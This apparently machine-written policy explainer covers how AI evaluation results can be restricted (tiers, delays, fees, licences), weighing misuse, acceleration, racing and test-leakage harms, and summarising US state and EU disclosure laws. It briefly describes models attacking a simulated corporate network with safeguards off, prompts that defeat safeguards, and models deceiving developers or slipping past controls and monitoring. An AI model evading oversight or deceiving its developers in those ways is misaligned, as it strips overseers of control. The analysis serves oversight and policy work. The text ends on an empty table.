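# Restricting access to AI evaluation results: disclosure tiers, publication delays, fees and licences

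## What an AI evaluation result is and who can restrict it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds such tests, uses the word to cover the test conditions, the tasks, the grading and how the testers report their findings. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding software vulnerabilities or troubleshooting a laboratory protocol. Companies and governments run these tests on the most advanced models partly because the same skills would help criminals. The evaluation result is everything the test produces: scores, the uncertainty around them, the testers' interpretation, transcripts of what the model did, and any weaknesses found. Network defenders and attackers can both use much of this, so someone has to decide who sees it, when, at what price and on what terms.

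### One test, from design to report

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the result of a test called Zero Energy. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models and often gets access to them before launch. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can carry out an attack without harming anyone.

Work on such a test starts well before the testers have a model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes AISI's practice from about 2024. The team starts with a risk model, a description of how some ability could lead to real harm. It designs tasks around that pathway and collects baseline scores from people or other models for comparison. Staff also preregister the exercise by writing and reviewing the methods, and even a draft of the report, before they touch the model, because a launch date may leave them only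 days or weeks for testing.

The worry behind Zero Energy was that an AI system could break into a well-run company network by itself. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as an enterprise network with a reviewed security design and no intentionally planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design and build. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network, which AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps, as that of a fictional research company with separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the architecture. Each model began on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login credentials for the Windows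 domains. Its only instruction was to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the research domain's administrator.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. They can tune it only once they have access to the model. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result measures what the models can do, not what the public versions let users do.

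### What the test produced

An AI evaluation produces a headline score, a measure of uncertainty, example tasks, full methods, elicitation details, transcripts and sometimes a list of specific weaknesses.

Mathur reports the Zero Energy results in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, its predecessor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

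If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 are strong evidence of a high success rate but not of a perfect one, because a model with a true rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of that result (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The runs also varied in length. Help Net Security gives GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* explains that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, so both figures are correct. A reader who saw only the shorter time would think the model was about three times as fast as it usually is.

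A score reported without its test conditions misleads readers even more about what it means. The range had automated endpoint protection but no human or AI defenders to respond to alarms. A standard Windows protection for credentials was off, and the patches predated September 2026. A router fault also let the models reach internal servers directly from their starting machine, which AISI had not intended. The institute still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is fair for elicitation, since a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could all raise performance. It is less well supported for real companies, because the absence of defenders and the router fault made the task easier.

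*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting methods, with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests. A report that meets them gives the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques, the grading process, the number of runs, and a human baseline or a reason for not having one. It also includes at least one sample question with an answer, redacted where necessary, because an example shows the difficulty of a test better than a description does.

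Elicitation details can change how a reader interprets the same score. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into nine milestones so that an unfinished attack earns partial credit. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving at that limit, so the score is incomplete without the token budget.

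Transcripts are the step-by-step record of a run. AISI's published account describes the Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. A defender can act on that description, but somebody trying to copy the attack would want the commands in the transcripts. Specific weaknesses are even more sensitive. They may be flaws in software that real organisations use, or prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and developers need to know about them to fix them. Material like this is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave it out of a public report if an independent body sees it and vouches for it in the report.

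### Who holds results, and who wants them

Developers, the companies that build the models, hold the results of their own tests. They publish a selection in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers biological and chemical threats, autonomy and cyber abilities, and has a section on external testing. Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Irregular, are outside organisations that test a model or examine its developer's practices. Government institutes such as AISI do similar work and can also draw on national security information that private testers lack.

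Often no single party has the whole result. AISI wanted to give companies enough information to trust its findings without revealing its full testing methodology. Developers choose how much of their internal testing to show outsiders. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts the options into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure, and notes that more disclosure helps evaluators interpret their own findings but adds security risk. Findings also go back to the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that evaluators hand over their full private findings before they publish anything, as METR did in pilot assessments. So after an outside test, at least two parties usually hold findings, and either can publish what the other would rather keep private unless a contract prevents it.

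Different holders can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reported that the model scored 100% on individual network-attack challenges but made no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. About three months later, AISI reported that the same model had beaten a hardened simulated network in every completed run. "Hardened" may not mean the same thing in the two tests, and the router fault helped the model in the second. A regulator with only one of these reports would still have a poor picture of the model.

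Regulators want results so they can decide whether a model calls for action. Defenders want them early. In response to Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or before as probably out of date and to patch vulnerabilities within hours. Developers can learn from a rival's tests or compare safeguards. Buyers need to know how the product on sale behaves, and Zero Energy is less useful to them than it looks because that product has its safeguards on.

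Researchers want enough detail to check a company's claims. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled all the public evidence it could find on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview to judge whether the model was as big an advance as Anthropic described. The wider public also has a stake in whether companies' claims are accurate. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

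### The four controls

A holder can restrict a result by audience, time, price or terms of use, and can combine them.

Disclosure tiers restrict results by audience. Each tier specifies an audience and the kinds of information it may receive. The institutes already use something similar internally. For example, AISI divided its staff into groups with named lists and need-to-know access, and gave code names to the main companies and to each pre-deployment exercise. A publication delay restricts results by time. The holder keeps a finished result from the public until a set date or an event such as a software fix.

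The twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost roughly $2,000 in total if the median run is typical. The main expenses are the five months of design and building, and the staff. Cost recovery means setting fees that together cover the cost of producing the results. Such fees will shut out some readers, even though the marginal cost of supplying an existing result to one more reader is close to zero. Donors and governments currently pay much of the cost. In a call for proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million for work on evaluations.

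A licence sets out how a recipient may use, quote or pass on evaluation results. In contracts between evaluators and developers, a redaction right lets the developer remove specified kinds of information from the evaluator's report before publication, and an exit clause lets the developer block publication altogether.

The holder of a result can use any of these controls to hide selective publication, which means choosing which results to publish based on what they show. An outsider who learns that a report is late or missing cannot easily tell whether the holder is protecting the public or itself.

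### Access to the result and access to the model

Restricting a result is a separate decision from restricting the model, and in 2026 the public could often read about models it could not use. Anthropic described Claude Mythos as too powerful for general release, but AISI published results on it in April and again in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, in the May results, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, the top cyber threshold in its own safety framework, for its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra.

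The order was reversed for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Diario TI, AISI tested the pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, the model launched in the middle of that month, and the result was published on 1 December. The model was in use for about two weeks before the public learned how it had done on Zero Energy. Delaying the launch would have delayed the risk whatever happened to the report, but delaying the result did not.

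A developer can also prevent a result from existing. If it stops cooperating with an institute that depends on it for access to models, the institute has no result to publish or withhold. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that the two companies would not give AISI access to new models. AISI did test an OpenAI model before release in November, so any refusal by OpenAI did not last.

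### Why results are hard to keep in

How long a restriction holds depends largely on whether the test is public or private. Anyone can obtain the tasks in a public test. One example is Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that British and American government institutes used when testing two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account and a modest budget can often rerun a public test and publish the score, even if the original result is under a restrictive licence.

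Developers of private tests withhold the tasks mainly to protect the scores, rather than to keep dangerous information secret. Published questions tend to end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. Open Philanthropy therefore asked applicants to keep a representative test set private when publishing a benchmark, and to measure the gap between scores on the private and published sets. Whoever holds a private set also controls the result, since nobody else can reproduce it.

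Those who hold a pre-release model have the same control until the model is released. Those who hold a version without safeguards have it for longer, because a customer who repeats the test on the public version may get refusals and record a lower score. For reasons like these, McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication.

These advantages also shrink over time. The NCSC, citing AISI, estimates that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the frontier, and expects them to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. After that, outsiders could measure the same abilities without asking OpenAI. A holder who restricts a released model's headline score on a public test gains perhaps a few days. But outsiders cannot recover transcripts, private tasks or unfixed weaknesses just by running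 the test again.

### What exists today

Much of an access regime already exists as informal practice. Developers publish system cards, evaluators and institutes publish reports, and some evaluators brief the developer privately first. Sharing with governments is often discretionary. In one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company says it will "aim to share" information with authorities when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The framework contains no commitment to publish evaluation reports.

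The more formal arrangements are still proposals. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, ranging from full publication through redaction and controlled access to time-locked release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would have evaluators report which audiences received results at each stage and what limited publication, which would make selective publication much easier to spot. Fees and licences are even less developed. No complete regime that combines them with publication delays appears to exist for AI evaluation results, so a designer has to borrow them from other fields.

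## Deciding whether publication would do harm

People who want to withhold an evaluation result usually worry that publishing it might help criminals misuse a model, speed up AI development, push developers into a more dangerous race, or leak test questions into training data. Different parts of a result cause these harms, so whoever holds it can often remove the dangerous part and publish the rest. Researchers have built formal models of racing, and experts have given opinions about faster development, but concerns about misuse and leaked test questions rest mostly on reasoning about how somebody could use the material.

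### Helping people misuse a model

A score alone gives an attacker very little help. Someone who reads that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of Zero Energy learns which model to try, but not how to get past its safeguards or what instructions to give it. An attacker can't use the model before it goes on sale, and can find out a lot afterwards by trying it.

Publishing methods is riskier. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that a bad actor could apply an evaluator's elicitation techniques to similar models. It recommends particular care with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. The paper also calls test datasets dual use, because other people could fine-tune a model (train it further) on them. A set of hard questions about a laboratory protocol, with good answers, could be used this way. Transcripts carry both risks because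 they contain the task and the steps that solved it. An attacker could use a list of unfixed software flaws without further work.

Tests built around real infrastructure can also reveal details of that infrastructure. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example that estimating the risk AI cyber attacks pose to a country's own networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks. A report on that work could help attackers even if they had no interest in AI.

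A delay reduces this harm if it gives people time to reduce the risk. Once a vendor has fixed a software flaw and users have installed the fix, the flaw is much less useful to an attacker. An elicitation technique has no equivalent fix. It may work just as well on next year's open-weight model, when more people will have a capable model to use it on, so a delay could make the eventual harm worse. It is safer to leave such techniques out of the public report and share them with a restricted audience.

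It also matters who gets the result during the delay. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of AI systems, and concludes that a temporary capability gap improves welfare whereas public release leads to a race in which neither side gains ground. This is weak evidence about evaluation results, partly because the paper is about releasing AI systems and partly because a panel of language models supplied its capability estimates. But the same reasoning applies to evaluation results, because a delay gives defenders a head start only if they see the result before others do.

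### Speeding up AI development

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy took this harm seriously when her team was about to fund more measurement of language models. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (Cotra, 2023) explains that measurements might cause it by revealing commercial uses and attracting investment, or by helping researchers improve their model designs and training more quickly.

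Investors can respond to a headline score, but researchers get more from tasks they can rerun and from details of the agent, the software that lets a language model use tools and work through many steps. The subject of the test also matters. A good test of automated AI research gives developers a way to measure progress towards something they badly want, whereas few of them can sell a model that is better at troubleshooting a pathogen protocol.

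A delay postpones the effect on investment until publication, or until the product goes on sale and investors can judge it for themselves. The benefit of delaying publication of a method depends on how soon somebody else discovers it. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, pointed out in 2023 that people had independently discovered chain of thought (having a model write out its reasoning before it answers) several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

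Christiano argued that evaluators should share much more. His organisation's evaluation team had just described some tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts or details of the agents. He thought the team should eventually publish this kind of material, including small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results.

His main reason was that underestimating AI is dangerous. Developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security, and even a cautious developer may rely on a control that the model can get around. He also expected governments to respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. He put the benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, which he called a wild guess.

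Christiano had several reasons for thinking the harm was small. People in the field already have a good sense of what models can do, so published results mainly inform outsiders. Developers were already short of computing power and trained scientists, which limits how much extra enthusiasm can achieve. Earlier investment also uses up easy improvements that would otherwise have come later. For agents, Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once systems were very powerful. If both guesses are right, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now (0.5 × 2 = 1).

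Christiano separately argued that agents built from small steps that people can read are easier to supervise than a single system trained end to end to get results. Progress on such agents might therefore be good for safety even if it made AI more useful sooner.

Readers attacked this part most directly. One replied that developers would get better agents by training them end to end on complicated tasks, which would remove the readable steps, but still thought that sharing capability results was probably good. The argument about giving back time has a different weakness. It is strongest when agents get little attention and easy improvements remain, and that assumption looks dated now that AISI has watched agents attack a network for 15 hours or more without help.

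The danger an evaluator adds also depends on what others would have built anyway. Building an agent in a controlled setting adds little danger if hobbyists are about to build the same one, but may add a lot if the agent is much better than anyone else would have built. Evaluators therefore face a trade-off, because stronger elicitation makes a score more informative but also makes the method behind it more hazardous.

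Another worry was that developers might compete for the best score on a dangerous-capability test. One reader suggested reporting only the best performance on each task across all the models. The evaluation team replied that it had published only the number of agents that completed each task, which also makes it hard to compare companies. Summary results like these remove most of the information needed to rank developers but still convey most of the warning about dangerous capabilities.

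The objection I would expect to matter most in practice is about the benefits.

If nobody acts on a worrying result, publishing it has only drawbacks. Nate Soares, one of the people Cotra surveyed, doubted there was any workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities, and thought evaluations could easily create a false sense of security. Zero Energy partly answers his doubt, because the NCSC told organisations to change how they defend themselves, but it doesn't show that a result would make a developer slow down.

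### What Open Philanthropy's survey found

Cotra ran her survey to guard against the unilateralist's curse. When several people could each take the same action alone, the one who most overestimates its value tends to go ahead, even if most of the others think it harmful. She emailed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and 30 replied.

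The email said that she wanted to ask researchers for better measurements of what systems built from language models can do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits outweighed that harm, because the work could convince people that powerful AI was close (if it was) and allow precautions that depend on what models can do. Recipients could read a one-page summary of the arguments and a four-page description of the projects.

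Asked for their overall view, leaving aside other uses of the money, they answered as follows:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

A separate question asked for respondents' first reactions, before they had thought deeply or deferred to others. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 (37%) felt torn or found it complicated. Some of those 11 still favoured it, including Oliver Habryka, who leaned positive. He said his answer depended on how much advanced agent research the money would pay for, and that a $5 million training run would seem bad to him.

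Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been against the idea, a majority of 25 out of 47 (53%) would still have been in favour. The way Cotra asked is a bigger problem than non-response. She chose the recipients, gave her own view in the invitation and worked for an important funder in their field, and a critic pointed out that the replies were not anonymous. The survey also asked about funding measurement in general, so a respondent could support that and still want to keep a particular transcript private.

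### Making developers race harder

Publishing a score can do harm in itself. Results on dangerous capabilities often track a model's overall ability, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* notes that a developer might therefore learn from them that it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more to winning than cutting corners on safety.

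A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

"Racing to the Precipice" compares three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. The first is the safest, but AI developers already know their own capability because they test their own models. Publishing evaluation results moves developers towards the third situation.

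If two developers each know only their own capability, each sets its safety at that capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at the gap between them divided by e, again up to 1. It does so because the follower can overtake only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking earns the follower at most s minus the gap, while staying behind earns it (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if e × s is at most the gap.

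Suppose e = 1 and µ = 3, and that developer A has a capability of 2.0 and developer B has 1.6. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 1 and B chooses 0.8. A wins with a score of 1.0 to B's 0.8, and because A's safety level is 1, there is no disaster. If both capabilities are published, A learns that it leads by only 0.4 and cuts its safety level to 0.4 to stay ahead, which raises the chance of disaster to 60%.

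Publication has the opposite effect if A has 1.2 and B has 0.1. Without publication, A doesn't know how far ahead it is and chooses a safety level of 0.6. After publication, A can see that B is no threat and chooses full safety.

| Chance of disaster (e = 1, µ = 3) | Each knows only its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| A = 2.0, B = 1.6 | 0% | 60% |
| A = 1.2, B = 0.1 | 40% | 0% |
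| Average over all possible pairs | 14.8% | 29.6% |

So publication doubles the average risk in this case, but it can lower the risk under other parameter values. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the same formulas give an average risk of 77.8% when capabilities are private and 66.7% when they are public.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes two of the assumptions in Armstrong's model. One is that the developer with the highest score always wins. In the newer model, a higher score only makes winning more likely, and a parameter called decisiveness, m, controls by how much. A developer whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20.

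This changes the conclusion. At e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, private capabilities are more dangerous than public ones when m is below about 6, and less dangerous when it is above that. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners only slightly improves a developer's chance of winning. Two developers who know they are close have the most to gain from small improvements when luck matters little, so they also become careful fastest as luck matters more. At the other extreme, where the best score always wins, Armstrong's formulas put both risks at about 49.5% for these settings, so publication makes almost no difference.

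The other change lets the loser's carelessness cause harm too. Armstrong's model counts only the winner's safety level, but a developer that finishes second may still run dangerous experiments during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises as the loser's share of responsibility grows, because each developer gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This happens whether capabilities are public or private, so it is a reason to worry about races in general but is of little help in deciding whether to publish.

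The paper uses the Cold War to illustrate its model. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that buildup. But information can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik publicly demonstrated a small Soviet lead, which made the United States hurry its own satellite programme. These cases were chosen to illustrate the argument, so they don't test it.

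In a plain summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and they warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs. It's hard to say whether AI is still at that stage. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and successive language models seem to fit that description. But both papers describe a single race with one prize, while AI companies sell one model after another. A rival also learns much less from a test score than it would in the papers' models, where disclosure reveals a developer's exact capability.

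Models that follow a race over time give a different reason to publish, because they suggest that firms can hold back more easily when they see each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety work advances at a steady rate. The firms risk disaster only when the leader's capability gets ahead of safety. Under some conditions they hold back without a government forcing them to. That becomes harder if each firm's internal progress stays hidden until deployment, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when disaster risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition.

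The hidden period in Fudenberg and Koh's model differs from a publication delay because it also delays the profits and dangers of a new capability. Still, the heads of several American AI companies publicly supported slowing development in September 2026 to let safety catch up. If they mean it, each will want evidence about what the others have built.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but increased their risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had chosen it.

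The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported, and the finding comes from a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants. After both players had played safe, the one who was ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers varied only the size of the risk and had no comparison group that knew less about its opponent, so the experiment can't show whether hiding results would have helped.

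Delaying publication of evaluation results could reduce racing between developers if it hides a small lead, but could increase racing if rivals imagine a large one. A delay has less effect once the model is on sale, because rivals can then test the model themselves. Publishing less detailed results may work better than withholding them entirely. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests setting reporting thresholds high to avoid sharing granular information. A developer could then report that a model had crossed a danger threshold without telling competitors exactly how far ahead it was.

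### Leaking test questions into training data

Publishing a test's tasks and answers, or transcripts that repeat them, can inflate later capability scores. It can also spoil a safety test, because a model may learn to behave well only on the familiar questions. Publishing a percentage score does not carry these risks, because it reveals no questions.

Leaked test questions mainly harm future users of the test, so the risk of a leak is a poor reason to hold back the score. Delaying publication of the questions helps only if the evaluator plans to retire them first. Otherwise the same leak happens later. The evaluator can instead publish a few sample questions, stop using them for scoring and keep the rest private.

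### Who pays when a result stays private

Defenders have the strongest claim to early information. Thousands of organisations may need to patch faster because of a result like Zero Energy, and an institute can't brief them all in confidence. Most of them need the finding, the test conditions and practical advice, but not the full transcript. Software vendors need the details of flaws in their own products, which an evaluator can send privately.

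Regulators can often work from a private copy of the results, but outside experts can't find mistakes in evidence they haven't seen, and a government will struggle to justify a costly rule with a secret test. Many of the people who have to prepare for threats from AI also work outside government. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats evaluations as a source of lower bounds on what AI systems can do, and warns that people who severely underestimate those systems will probably be unprepared for the threats.

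The public needs results to check what companies claim about their products. But a low score can mislead people, especially if the testers made little effort to elicit the model's full capabilities, so scores should be published with the test conditions. Leaving out the conditions to save space or avoid embarrassment does more harm than most of the disclosures that developers worry about.

Overall, the case is strong for withholding working attack details, powerful elicitation techniques and live test questions, but much weaker for withholding headline scores. Acceleration is a real harm, but most of Cotra's respondents thought the benefits of measurement outweighed it, and the race models give conflicting results on whether secrecy helps. The decision to publish is hardest for scores of unreleased models in a close race, and for scores from tests of automated AI research, where rivals may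 learn something they can use straight away.

### Three questions to ask

A holder can ask these questions about each part of a result separately:

1. Who would learn something new? Leave out people who already know it, or who could cheaply run the test themselves.
2. What could they do with it? Name an action and the people able to take it. "It could be misused" is too vague to justify withholding anything.
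3. Who loses if it is withheld? Include people who would have acted on the information and people who would have found errors in it.

If the second question turns up no specific harm, evaluators should publish the results. Otherwise, they should remove only as much as is needed to prevent the harm, and delay publication only when some event will make the information safer. If the dangerous part includes information that defenders need, evaluators should give it to defenders under restrictions.

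The Zero Energy score passes easily, because defenders learned from it that their old risk analyses were out of date, while attackers learned little they could use. The report should also include the router fault and the absence of human defenders, since readers need both to interpret the score and nobody could use them to break into a real company. The full transcripts should stay restricted, because a summary of the techniques would serve most defenders almost as well. If the models had found a flaw in software that real companies use, the vendor should have been told first and the public after the fix.

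## What the law requires developers to disclose

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all had laws requiring large AI developers to disclose some evaluation results. The three state laws require developers to publish a summary when they launch a model, and to report privately to the state on accidents and on risks from their own use of their models. No fee, licence or publication delay can override these duties. These duties are light, though, because the developer writes the summary and can keep it short.

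The California, New York and Illinois laws share much of their wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as versions of one template. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of its duties start a year later.

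### Who has to disclose results

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian act. The act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains or starts to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

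Only large frontier developers have to publish evaluation results. Smaller ones publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Revenue determines which developers count as large, which is odd because a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a very dangerous model without having to publish any results. New York originally used computing power, but switched to revenue in a 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

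These disclosure duties apply to developers, not outside evaluators. A developer must say to what extent third-party evaluators were involved but doesn't have to publish what they wrote. Whether the evaluators can publish it themselves depends on their contract with the developer.

### What the public gets

A large developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A system card counts if it contains this information.

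The timing rule limits publication delays. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, so releasing it to a few selected customers triggers the duty to publish the report, even if the developer calls the launch a limited preview. Giving the model to an outside evaluator for testing doesn't count as deployment.

The duty also limits fees and licences. The developer must publish "clearly and conspicuously", which would be hard to do behind a paywall. If it buys a test from an outside firm for its catastrophic-risk assessment, it must still summarise the result, even if the firm's licence restricts publication. It therefore needs to check before signing that the licence allows a summary.

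The acts don't specify how detailed a summary must be. Developers don't have to disclose the number of runs, the elicitation techniques, the token budget or which safeguards were active, all of which a reader needs to interpret a score. The main protection against a badly incomplete report is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

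The state acts also tie the reporting duty to a model's launch. If better elicitation reveals a dangerous capability a month after launch, the developer doesn't have to publish a new transparency report until it releases a new or substantially modified model.

### What the authorities get

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, such as the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight while working on its code. These summaries are normally due every three months. A Californian developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing, but New York must agree to any change. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

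All frontier developers, including small ones, must also report critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

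The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), if this causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

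The fourth type doesn't require harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A high score on a dangerous-capability test does not count as any of these types of incident.

### What developers can redact

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.law), a developer can redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

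Developers may not withhold information because it is embarrassing or simply to keep competitors uninformed. A developer could plausibly call an elicitation technique a trade secret, but it would have more trouble arguing that its model's ability to break into a company network is one.

The rule requires developers to explain redactions, but not what they leave out of a summary in the first place. A developer that wants to say little about its methods can therefore write a shorter summary.

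From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of the published documents, though the developer can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The state's copy may have redactions too, even though the law is meant to help the state check on developers. The act also exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, so the General Assembly seems to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes.

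### The European rules

The EU relies more on its regulator. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, keep documentation of the results for the AI Office (the EU body that supervises these providers) and report serious incidents to it. In the 2024 text, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

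A provider can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, as published in July 2025, they must also submit a Model Report on each model's risks, including evaluation results. They have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. These rules may have been amended since.

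| Instrument | Who must disclose results | What the public gets | What the authority gets | Grounds for redacting public documents | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
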